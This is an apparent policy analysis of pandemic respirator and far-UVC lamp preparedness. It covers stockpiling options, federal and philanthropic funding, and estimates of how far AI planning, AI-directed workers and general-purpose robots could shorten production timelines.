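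FAS would require organisations that receive federal emergency-preparedness money to keep access to at least one reusable respirator for each critical employee, and OSHA could extend the rule to other employers. Employers could store the respirators themselves, pay someone else to store them, or buy an option that obliges a manufacturer to produce them when a pandemic starts. Options would be cheaper to hold than stored respirators, but they would help only if the factory could deliver within weeks. FAS says the government could also attach similar conditions for better ventilation or germicidal lamps.

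FAS addressed this proposal to the administration that took office in 2025, which doesn't appear to have adopted it. California and New York have a narrower version that requires hospitals to stockpile one to three months of protective equipment, but most of these hospitals still meet the requirement with disposable N95s.

Standby contracts would pay manufacturers to keep production capacity ready. According to FAS, the federal government funded some of this after COVID-19, but Congress later took back the money. On the earlier estimate, the facepiece moulds for 40 million respirators would cost about $1.6 million a year over ten years, not including reserving presses and running trials. The silicone would cost another $38 million and would have to be rotated through ordinary production because it doesn't keep indefinitely. A standby contract would work best alongside a stockpile that protects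 the most exposed workers during the first weeks.

Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, a military programme, airlines promise aircraft for emergencies and get government business in return. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, published in August 2026, proposes a similar reserve for drug discovery, computing and biological manufacturing. Governments could make the same deal with companies that mould silicone, offering regular orders in exchange for a promise to switch to making respirator facepieces in an emergency.

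Congress has already adopted one remedy, the 2021 Make PPE in America Act, which generally requires certain federal departments to buy US-made protective equipment on contracts of at least two years. In 2024 participants at the Johns Hopkins meeting still wanted to know whether every component had to be American, and data from the meeting showed that the country was becoming more reliant on imports again. The law doesn't require departments to buy more equipment, so it can't replace a stockpile budget. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, also pays hospitals extra for US-made surgical N95s, but it was unclear how many hospitals used the scheme.

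### Changing what BioShield can buy

Project BioShield, a federal fund for medical defences against biological and other attacks, can pay only for defences against agents that the Department of Homeland Security has formally declared a threat. In rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, Jacob Swett and Aman Patel of Blueprint Biosecurity ask Congress to remove this restriction. They argue that the federal government's advanced research programmes do not cover respirators, far-UVC, glycol vapour and air filtration, partly because those programmes focus on drugs and vaccines for particular diseases.

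A threat list is a poor way to choose equipment that works against any airborne pathogen. But removing the list would only allow officials to spend the money on respirators, not require them to. Companies that make anthrax and smallpox products would still compete for it, and they could reasonably argue that nobody else will buy their products. A separate budget for physical protection would be more reliable. Congress doesn't appear to have made either change.

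### Where the money went in 2026

The federal government could easily afford the first 200,000 respirators, which would have cost about 1% of the roughly $980 million Congress gave the Strategic National Stockpile in fiscal 2024. BioShield received another $825 million that year. NIOSH received $366.8 million for fiscal 2026, but that money must also fund its work on mining, farming and many other workplace dangers.

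Much of the new money linked to AI is for information and medicine. The British government is putting £100 million into its AI Biosecurity Lab. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in credits and model access rather than cash. The lab could use the credits to design a mask with AI, but it would still need cash to buy moulds and silicone.

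Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is finalising more than $130 million in grants for biological defence, cybersecurity, AI model safety and the effects of AI on young people. The biological priorities include protective equipment and indoor air cleaning, but Zaremba doesn't say how much they will get. An equal split among the four areas would give biological defence about $33 million.

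One of the foundation's grants gives SecureBio, a non-profit, $17.2 million to detect new pathogens faster. If this comes from the same programme, an equal split would leave about $15 million for other biological defence, enough to buy 600,000 elastomeric respirators at $25 each. Detection is still reasonable to fund. SecureBio plans to get results from a sample in three days instead of 14. In RAND's outbreak scenario, infections would grow about ninefold in those 11 days, so a faster warning would make any stock of respirators more useful.

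The foundation expects to spend more than $1 billion across all its programmes over the next year, so equipment could still receive much more funding. In September 2026 it announced over $125 million for scientific datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026, *Public Data for Health*). That would buy 5 million elastomeric respirators, nearly a third of what RAND recommends.

Policy plans mention equipment more often than they fund it. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggests that AI may speed up work on respirators and clean air but includes no budget. The Belfer Center recommends investing in the capacity to quickly supply protective equipment, tests, drugs and vaccines.

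In July, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added AI to the commission's technology priorities. Its recommended investments include disease surveillance, diagnostics, tracing the source of an attack and screening orders for genetic material, but not respirators or air cleaning. However, the commission says AI should strengthen its 15 earlier priorities, which include better protective equipment and ways to stop pathogens spreading in buildings. Among private efforts, ProEquip has the clearest plan to buy respirators in bulk.

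## Which steps would AI shorten, and by how much?

AI systems that only design and plan would probably cut about one month from a six-month effort to make 40 million respirators of an existing design. They might save more than four months out of thirteen on a new respirator, because it needs more design work. Most of the remaining time would go on cutting moulds, running machines and waiting for approval. Robots that could do factory work would save far more, but a buyer could get much of the same benefit sooner by paying for spare moulds.

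### Adding up the steps

A product reaches its users after a series of steps, most of which have to wait for the one before. If a step takes t months and AI makes it s times faster, it takes t/s months, so the total is

T = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + t₃/s₃ + …

Suppose a product takes 18 months, of which design and testing take 6. Making those two steps ten times faster gives

6/10 + 12 = 12.6 months

Even if design and testing were instant, the other steps would still take 12 months. Doubling the speed of those steps would save 6 months, slightly more than the 5.4 months saved by making design and testing ten times faster.

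In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect research in general to speed up just as unevenly. AI should help more with work that needs only reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, than with work that depends on slow experiments. Institutions with fixed schedules will also lag. In 2020, the FDA held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to give 15 days' public notice.

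### Four products, from drawing to delivery

The table estimates how many months each step would take today for an urgent, well-funded order of either 40 million respirators or 9 million lamps. That many lamps would give critical workplaces 2.5 eACH, based on RAND's larger floor-space figure. Most entries are rough assumptions.

| Step | Existing respirator | New, cheaper respirator | Krypton chloride lamps | Solid-state far-UVC lamps |
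|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design or research | 0 | 3 | 3 | 48 |
| Prototype tests | 0 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| Moulds or factory | 2 | 2.5 | 12 | 24 |
| Approval | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Production run | 3 | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| Delivery and installation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 13 | 33 | 96 |

Arburg built its mould in five weeks, but this order would need about a hundred moulds, so the table allows two months. Two months for approval is close to NIOSH's recent average, though an already approved model made in a new plant may need only a paperwork review. The totals measure the time until the last delivery. The first respirators of an existing design would arrive after about three months.

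The table has no row for materials because a company can order silicone and filter fabric while toolmakers cut the moulds. Materials add time only if they take longer to get than the moulds, as they did in 2020. If making the filters meant waiting 14 months for a new melt-blown line, the existing respirator would take up to 18 months instead of 6, and faster design wouldn't help.

The new respirator is meant to be cheap, durable and comfortable, and to fit almost everyone. According to *Innovating Respirators*, only prototypes exist so far.

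Building a lamp factory takes as long as the production run. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, found that new factories usually take 10 to 12 months to build in China and at least two years in most Western countries. The table uses 12 months, so a US factory might take a year longer. There is also some reason to doubt the industry's expansion plans. In a 2020 brochure, Far UV Technologies said it could make several thousand krypton chloride units a month and expected to make over a million in 2021, but in 2024 researchers found nobody producing such lamps at scale.

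The estimates in the solid-state column are the least certain. At least one start-up is developing a chip that halves the wavelength of blue laser light, so the estimate of four years of research may be too pessimistic. But it's also possible that none of the candidate technologies will work well enough. The 14 months of testing is the time it takes to run a lamp for 10,000 hours.

### Three stages of automation

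AI could affect these steps in three stages. In the first, it designs and plans while people run ordinary factories. In the second, it also tells workers what to do, moment by moment. In the third, general-purpose robots do most of the physical work. The table shows how many times faster each step becomes. These numbers are assumptions too, chosen to be fairly generous to AI.

| Step | AI planning | AI-directed workers | General-purpose robots |
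|---|---|---|---|
| Product design | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Solid-state research | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Prototype tests | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 10,000-hour lamp test | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moulds or factory | 1.25 | 2 | 4 |
| Approval | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Production run | 1.2 | 3 | 10 |
| Delivery and installation | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Dividing the months by these factors gives the following totals.

| Months to the last delivery | Today | AI planning | AI-directed workers | General-purpose robots |
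|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing respirator | 6 | 5.1 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| New, cheaper respirator | 13 | 8.6 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| Krypton chloride lamps | 33 | 25 | 14 | 7 |
| Solid-state far-UVC lamps | 96 | 66 | 47 | 32 |

In RAND's worst-case outbreak, half of all critical workers have caught the disease by day 79, or about 2.6 months. Only the existing respirator comes close to meeting that deadline, and only if AI directs the workers or robots replace them. A new respirator takes too long even with robots, because approval alone then takes up almost half of the total time.

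If AI designed the new respirator a hundred times faster instead of ten, it would save only another eight days. Getting the mould right the first time would save much more. Suppose half of all production moulds are faulty and each new attempt takes another 2.5 months. On average, a working mould then takes 5 months. If better prototypes raised the success rate to 90%, the average would fall to 2.8 months. That would save 2.2 months, nearly as much as the tenfold speed-up in design.

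AI may also be more useful for planning a production line than for designing a mask. Nonwovens Industry's *Advanced Concept Innovations* (2021) describes a company that took apart its existing equipment in 2020 and turned it into a high-speed N95 line. It was making general-purpose respirators after 45 days and NIOSH-approved N95s after about 60, while companies that ordered new machines often waited three to six months just for delivery. By late 2021 the company said it could make more than 70 million a month. If AI could help many factories do the same, it would save more time than the table assumes.

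Pandemics also leave some factories idle. Medical Plastics News' *Moulder Denroy Group Responds to Medical Face Mask Needs* describes a Northern Irish moulding company that turned to masks when its aerospace orders dried up. An AI planner with a list of every silicone press in the country and what each was making could find such companies in hours.

### When a better design removes a later step

Design is one step among several in the model, but a good design can also shorten or remove other steps. Arburg's mould took about 80 seconds to make each batch of masks. If thinner walls or a different silicone cut this to 60 seconds, the three-month production run would shrink by about three weeks, almost as much as AI planning saves on the whole order.

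Andrew Snyder-Beattie showed 80,000 Hours a half mask called the EM Pro, whose body is a single piece of silicone. Workers don't have to assemble the body, though they still have to add filters and straps. This would cut much of the labour, which was the largest item in the earlier cost estimate. But if the moulds limit the rate of production, the design would reduce the number of workers needed more than the production time.

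Skipping the fit test would save time that the table leaves out. At 15 minutes each, testing 40 million people would take 100,000 testers two and a half weeks. Snyder-Beattie says the EM Pro fits about 90% of faces at the first attempt without training. At that rate, 4 million of the 40 million wearers would have a poor fit, so the test would still be needed. Ordinary elastomerics did about as well in the simulated outbreak described earlier, where 92% of hospital workers passed their first test. To make the test unnecessary, a design would have to fit something like 99% of people or let wearers reliably detect a leak themselves. In an emergency, regulators could also accept a shorter test, as Claudio Dente, head of the respirator maker Dentec, suggests in the National Academies' *Standards and PPE Manufacturing Capacity*.

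Engineers can also design around what a factory already has. When ILC Dover needed a new hood for its powered respirators during COVID-19, it chose to design one that its plant could make immediately, with equipment and materials that were on site or easy to get. The company says it developed the hood in weeks and won NIOSH approval in record time. An AI could similarly design a slightly different hood for each of hundreds of factories, but every version might need its own approval.

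Approval also ties a stockpile to one design. AIHA's *NIOSH Grants Request from Reusable Respirators to Rescind One Approval* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the maker of the ElastoMaskPro, apparently the mask that Snyder-Beattie showed, gave up its approval for one N95 version. Nobody may now sell or use respirators with that approval number. The notice gives no reason and covers only one approval, but a government with 40 million of a single model would take a considerable risk.

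### AI-directed workers

The last two stages come from Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, which argues that AI could make physical production grow very fast once machines can build more machines. Before that happens, AI would make human workers more productive. They might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system could advise them on each task while coordinating the whole factory.

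Forethought estimates that AI could raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and the best firms produce about 3 times as much as the average firm. Office workers who moved into manual jobs could double the manual workforce. Multiplying these factors gives a 9- to 12-fold increase.

The model assumes a production run only three times faster, because AI advice can't shorten the time silicone takes to set. AI would help more with assembly, inspection and repairs, and it would let inexperienced people do work that now takes weeks of training. Some of the tenfold gain also comes from people changing jobs across the economy, which would be hard to organise in the first weeks of a pandemic, when most people should be at home.

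This stage needs no new robots, so it could start soon after AI systems become good enough at following what happens on a factory floor. Workers may object to constant monitoring, but they might accept it during a lethal pandemic if the factory also gave them good respirators.

### Why robots lag behind software

Forethought expects physical growth to start later than growth in AI software, and to be slower at first. AI developers have far more data on office work than on physical work, and virtual tasks avoid many real-world obstacles. Robots also improve more slowly than AI software. They might take one to four years to double in efficiency, while AI algorithms take a year or less.

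The most important difference between AI models and robots is how long it takes to make copies. A company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI model once it has trained it, but would need years to build millions of copies of a perfect robot. Even so, Forethought thinks the number of robots in the world could double in about a year once robots do all the work, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. Each year, US manufacturers produce goods worth about half as much as their machines and buildings, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Better management by AI could shorten that by a factor of two to four, though building new factories would offset some of the gain.

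Growth would then accelerate, because robots get cheaper to make as factories produce more of them. Forethought guesses that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Eventually, machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. Forethought bases this limit on fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days, and on rats, which take about six weeks. It says little about when factories could match these rates.

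### A faster estimate, and its delays

Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving reaches a similar doubling time in a different way in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (AI Frontiers, 2026). He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to estimate how fast they could grow if robots replaced every worker and most output went into building more capacity. He finds that they could double roughly every year with present methods, or in well under two years once he includes construction delays.

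Today's economy isn't set up for such growth, though, so the first doubling takes longer. In the more detailed calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, machinery output doubles within months because the country makes so little machinery compared with what rapid growth requires. Energy production takes about four years to double, then about two to double again. Running every factory around the clock shortens the first doubling to 2.4 years, but construction delays lengthen it to about four.

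Delays matter more as growth speeds up. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* illustrates this with an economy that reinvests everything it makes. Suppose its machines produce new machines worth a fraction a of their own value each year, and each new machine takes τ years to install. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = a·exp(−g·τ)

With a = 0.7 and no delay, the economy doubles in about a year. A six-month delay raises this to about 15 months. With that delay, making machines four times as productive cuts the doubling time to 6 months, which is less than a fourfold reduction. *Part 3* estimates a doubling time of four to eight months, including such delays, with older, cheaper production methods and no offices for human staff.

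*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* acknowledges that most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Jones and Tonetti, for example, calibrate their model of automation on about 70 years of US data instead of asking how fast machines could copy themselves. The past is a poor guide if robots can do every job, but a better one if a few important jobs stay with people. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because workers could move over from the other 19 tasks. This argument works for ordinary labour, but less well for a NIOSH test, because more people wouldn't make it finish sooner.

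Binder also assumes AI that can do any human job at a competitive cost. He wrote in August 2026 that existing systems were not close to this. His figures describe what could happen after such an advance, so they are no reason to expect factories to double their output next year.

### How many robots would masks take?

Robot production is growing quickly from a small base. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with the annual rate doubling in six months. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, they think output of 1.5 to 3 million a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. The main limits are new factories and precision gears for the joints. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd (2025) is far more optimistic and thinks converted car plants might make a billion robots a year within five years. But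 Todd bases this on the weight of material that car plants handle, which doesn't show that gear makers could keep up.

Respirator production doesn't depend on who is right. About 930 robots, or 6% of the humanoids made in 2025, working around the clock at human speed could replace the 2,800 assembly workers in the earlier estimate. At Todd's figure of $100,000 each, they would cost $93 million, compared with about $60 million in wages for the whole run. Enough robots already exist, but most can't yet do much useful work.

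Lamps, sealed suits and shelters for whole populations would gain more from an industrial explosion because the quantities are so much larger, but they might also have to compete with it. Binder expects that when robots become useful, investors will outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, raising the prices of physical goods at first. Toolmakers who could cut respirator moulds, for example, would earn more making robot parts.

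### Buy now or wait for cheaper goods?

If AI will make respirators cheaper, a government might save money by waiting. Waiting one year makes sense if the saving exceeds the expected loss:

P·(d + r + 1/L) > p·B

P is the price, d the yearly fall in price, r the interest rate and L the shelf life in years. The term 1/L appears because a respirator bought a year later also expires a year later. On the other side, p is the yearly chance of a severe pandemic, and B is the value of a respirator to its wearer during one.

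For a $25 respirator with the 10-year facepiece life that the Federation of American Scientists gives, 3% interest and a price that falls 20% a year, waiting saves

25 × (0.2 + 0.03 + 0.1) = $8.25

In the earlier example of a disease that kills 1% of those infected, a respirator was worth about $100 a year to its wearer if the risk of a pandemic was 0.2% a year. That is twelve times the saving from waiting, so waiting is worthwhile only if the risk is below about one in 6,000 a year.

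An employer who counts only lost working days has an expected loss of $3.40 a year and so should wait, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to employers.

A fixed budget makes waiting more attractive. Suppose a donor has $400 million, and a respirator costs $50 in a rush today but will cost $10 in two years. The donor can protect 8 million people now or 40 million people in two years. Over the next ten years, waiting would provide 320 million person-years of protection, compared with 80 million from buying now.

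But the price may not fall by itself. Snyder-Beattie is reasonably confident of reaching $10, though none of the planned savings requires better AI. If respirators followed the 20% fall in cost per doubling of output that Todd uses for robots, going from $25 to $10 would take a seventeenfold rise in output, and somebody would have to place the orders to cause it. A donor with limited money should therefore probably buy some respirators now for the most exposed workers and spend part of the rest on bringing down the cost. *The Four Pillars*, the written version of Snyder-Beattie's plan, also combines stockpiling with work to make respirators cheaper.

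Longer shelf lives also favour buying now. Occupational Health & Safety's *New NIOSH Bulletin Explains How to Sample and Test Stockpiled Respirators* (2026) describes a method for checking old stock that NIOSH published in November 2026. A stockpile manager takes 40 units at random from each production lot and runs three pass-or-fail laboratory tests on them. If all 40 pass, the manager can be 95% confident that fewer than about 7% of the lot would fail. If such tests let a government keep $25 respirators for 15 years instead of 10, the cost of each would fall from $2.50 to $1.67 a year.

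Waiting looks more sensible for far-UVC lamps. *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration* compares an established lamp at $2,500 with a newer, moderately brighter one at $500. Prices will probably fall further, and in the meantime box fans with filters can do much of the same job for far less. A government could buy enough lamps now for trials and a few high-risk buildings, which would also give manufacturers some experience, and buy millions later.

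The software engineer Patrick Huie is more pessimistic about hardware in general. In *AI and bio-terrorism*, Huie points out that 3M raised its respirator output only fourfold in the pandemic despite having plenty of cash, and concludes that vaccines are the only remaining option. This would follow if nobody could buy equipment beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse list time lags among the reasons not to leave a problem for later AI systems to solve, and this reason clearly applies to respirators.

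### Preparations that pay off with or without AI

Spare moulds are probably the best purchase after respirators themselves. If the government bought the 104 moulds in the earlier calculation, reserved presses and had the plants approved in advance, an order for 40 million respirators of an existing design would take 3.5 months instead of 6. AI planning alone would only reduce it to 5.1 months.

Twice as many moulds would halve the production run and bring the total to two months, which is shorter than both the 79-day deadline and the time it would take with AI-directed workers. The extra moulds would cost about $31 million, and production would also need twice as many presses and assembly workers, with enough filters and straps to match. The moulds would still be useful if AI improved, because robots need them too, but a better mask design could make them useless. It therefore makes sense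 to buy them for a model that already works well and that hospitals and factories use.

Several cheaper preparations would also help human engineers now and AI systems later:

- **Tested open designs.** Any factory could start from a design like the one in OpenAeros' *Open-Source Respirator Prototyping*, once engineers had tested it for leaks on a few hundred people and made a production mould that works.
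- **Performance data.** To the leak measurements suggested earlier, engineers should add filter results, the condition of masks after years in storage, and the designs that failed.
- **Faster tests.** Sandia National Laboratories' *Comprehensive Testing of Respiratory Personal Protective Equipment (PPE)* (2025) blames slow methods for holding up new manufacturers during COVID-19. The laboratory promotes a quicker method of its own, which outsiders still have to try in the field. Halving the two months for approval would save more time than any further speed-up in design.
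- **Standby production lines.** These need trained staff, a supply of silicone and filter fabric, and a contract that says who pays when the order comes.

A yearly trial run would show whether the standby lines work. If each of the 104 moulds ran for one day, they would make about 450,000 respirators, more than the federal stockpile bought in 2021. Engineers could record temperatures, cycle times and faults during the run, the kind of data an AI system would need to operate the presses itself.
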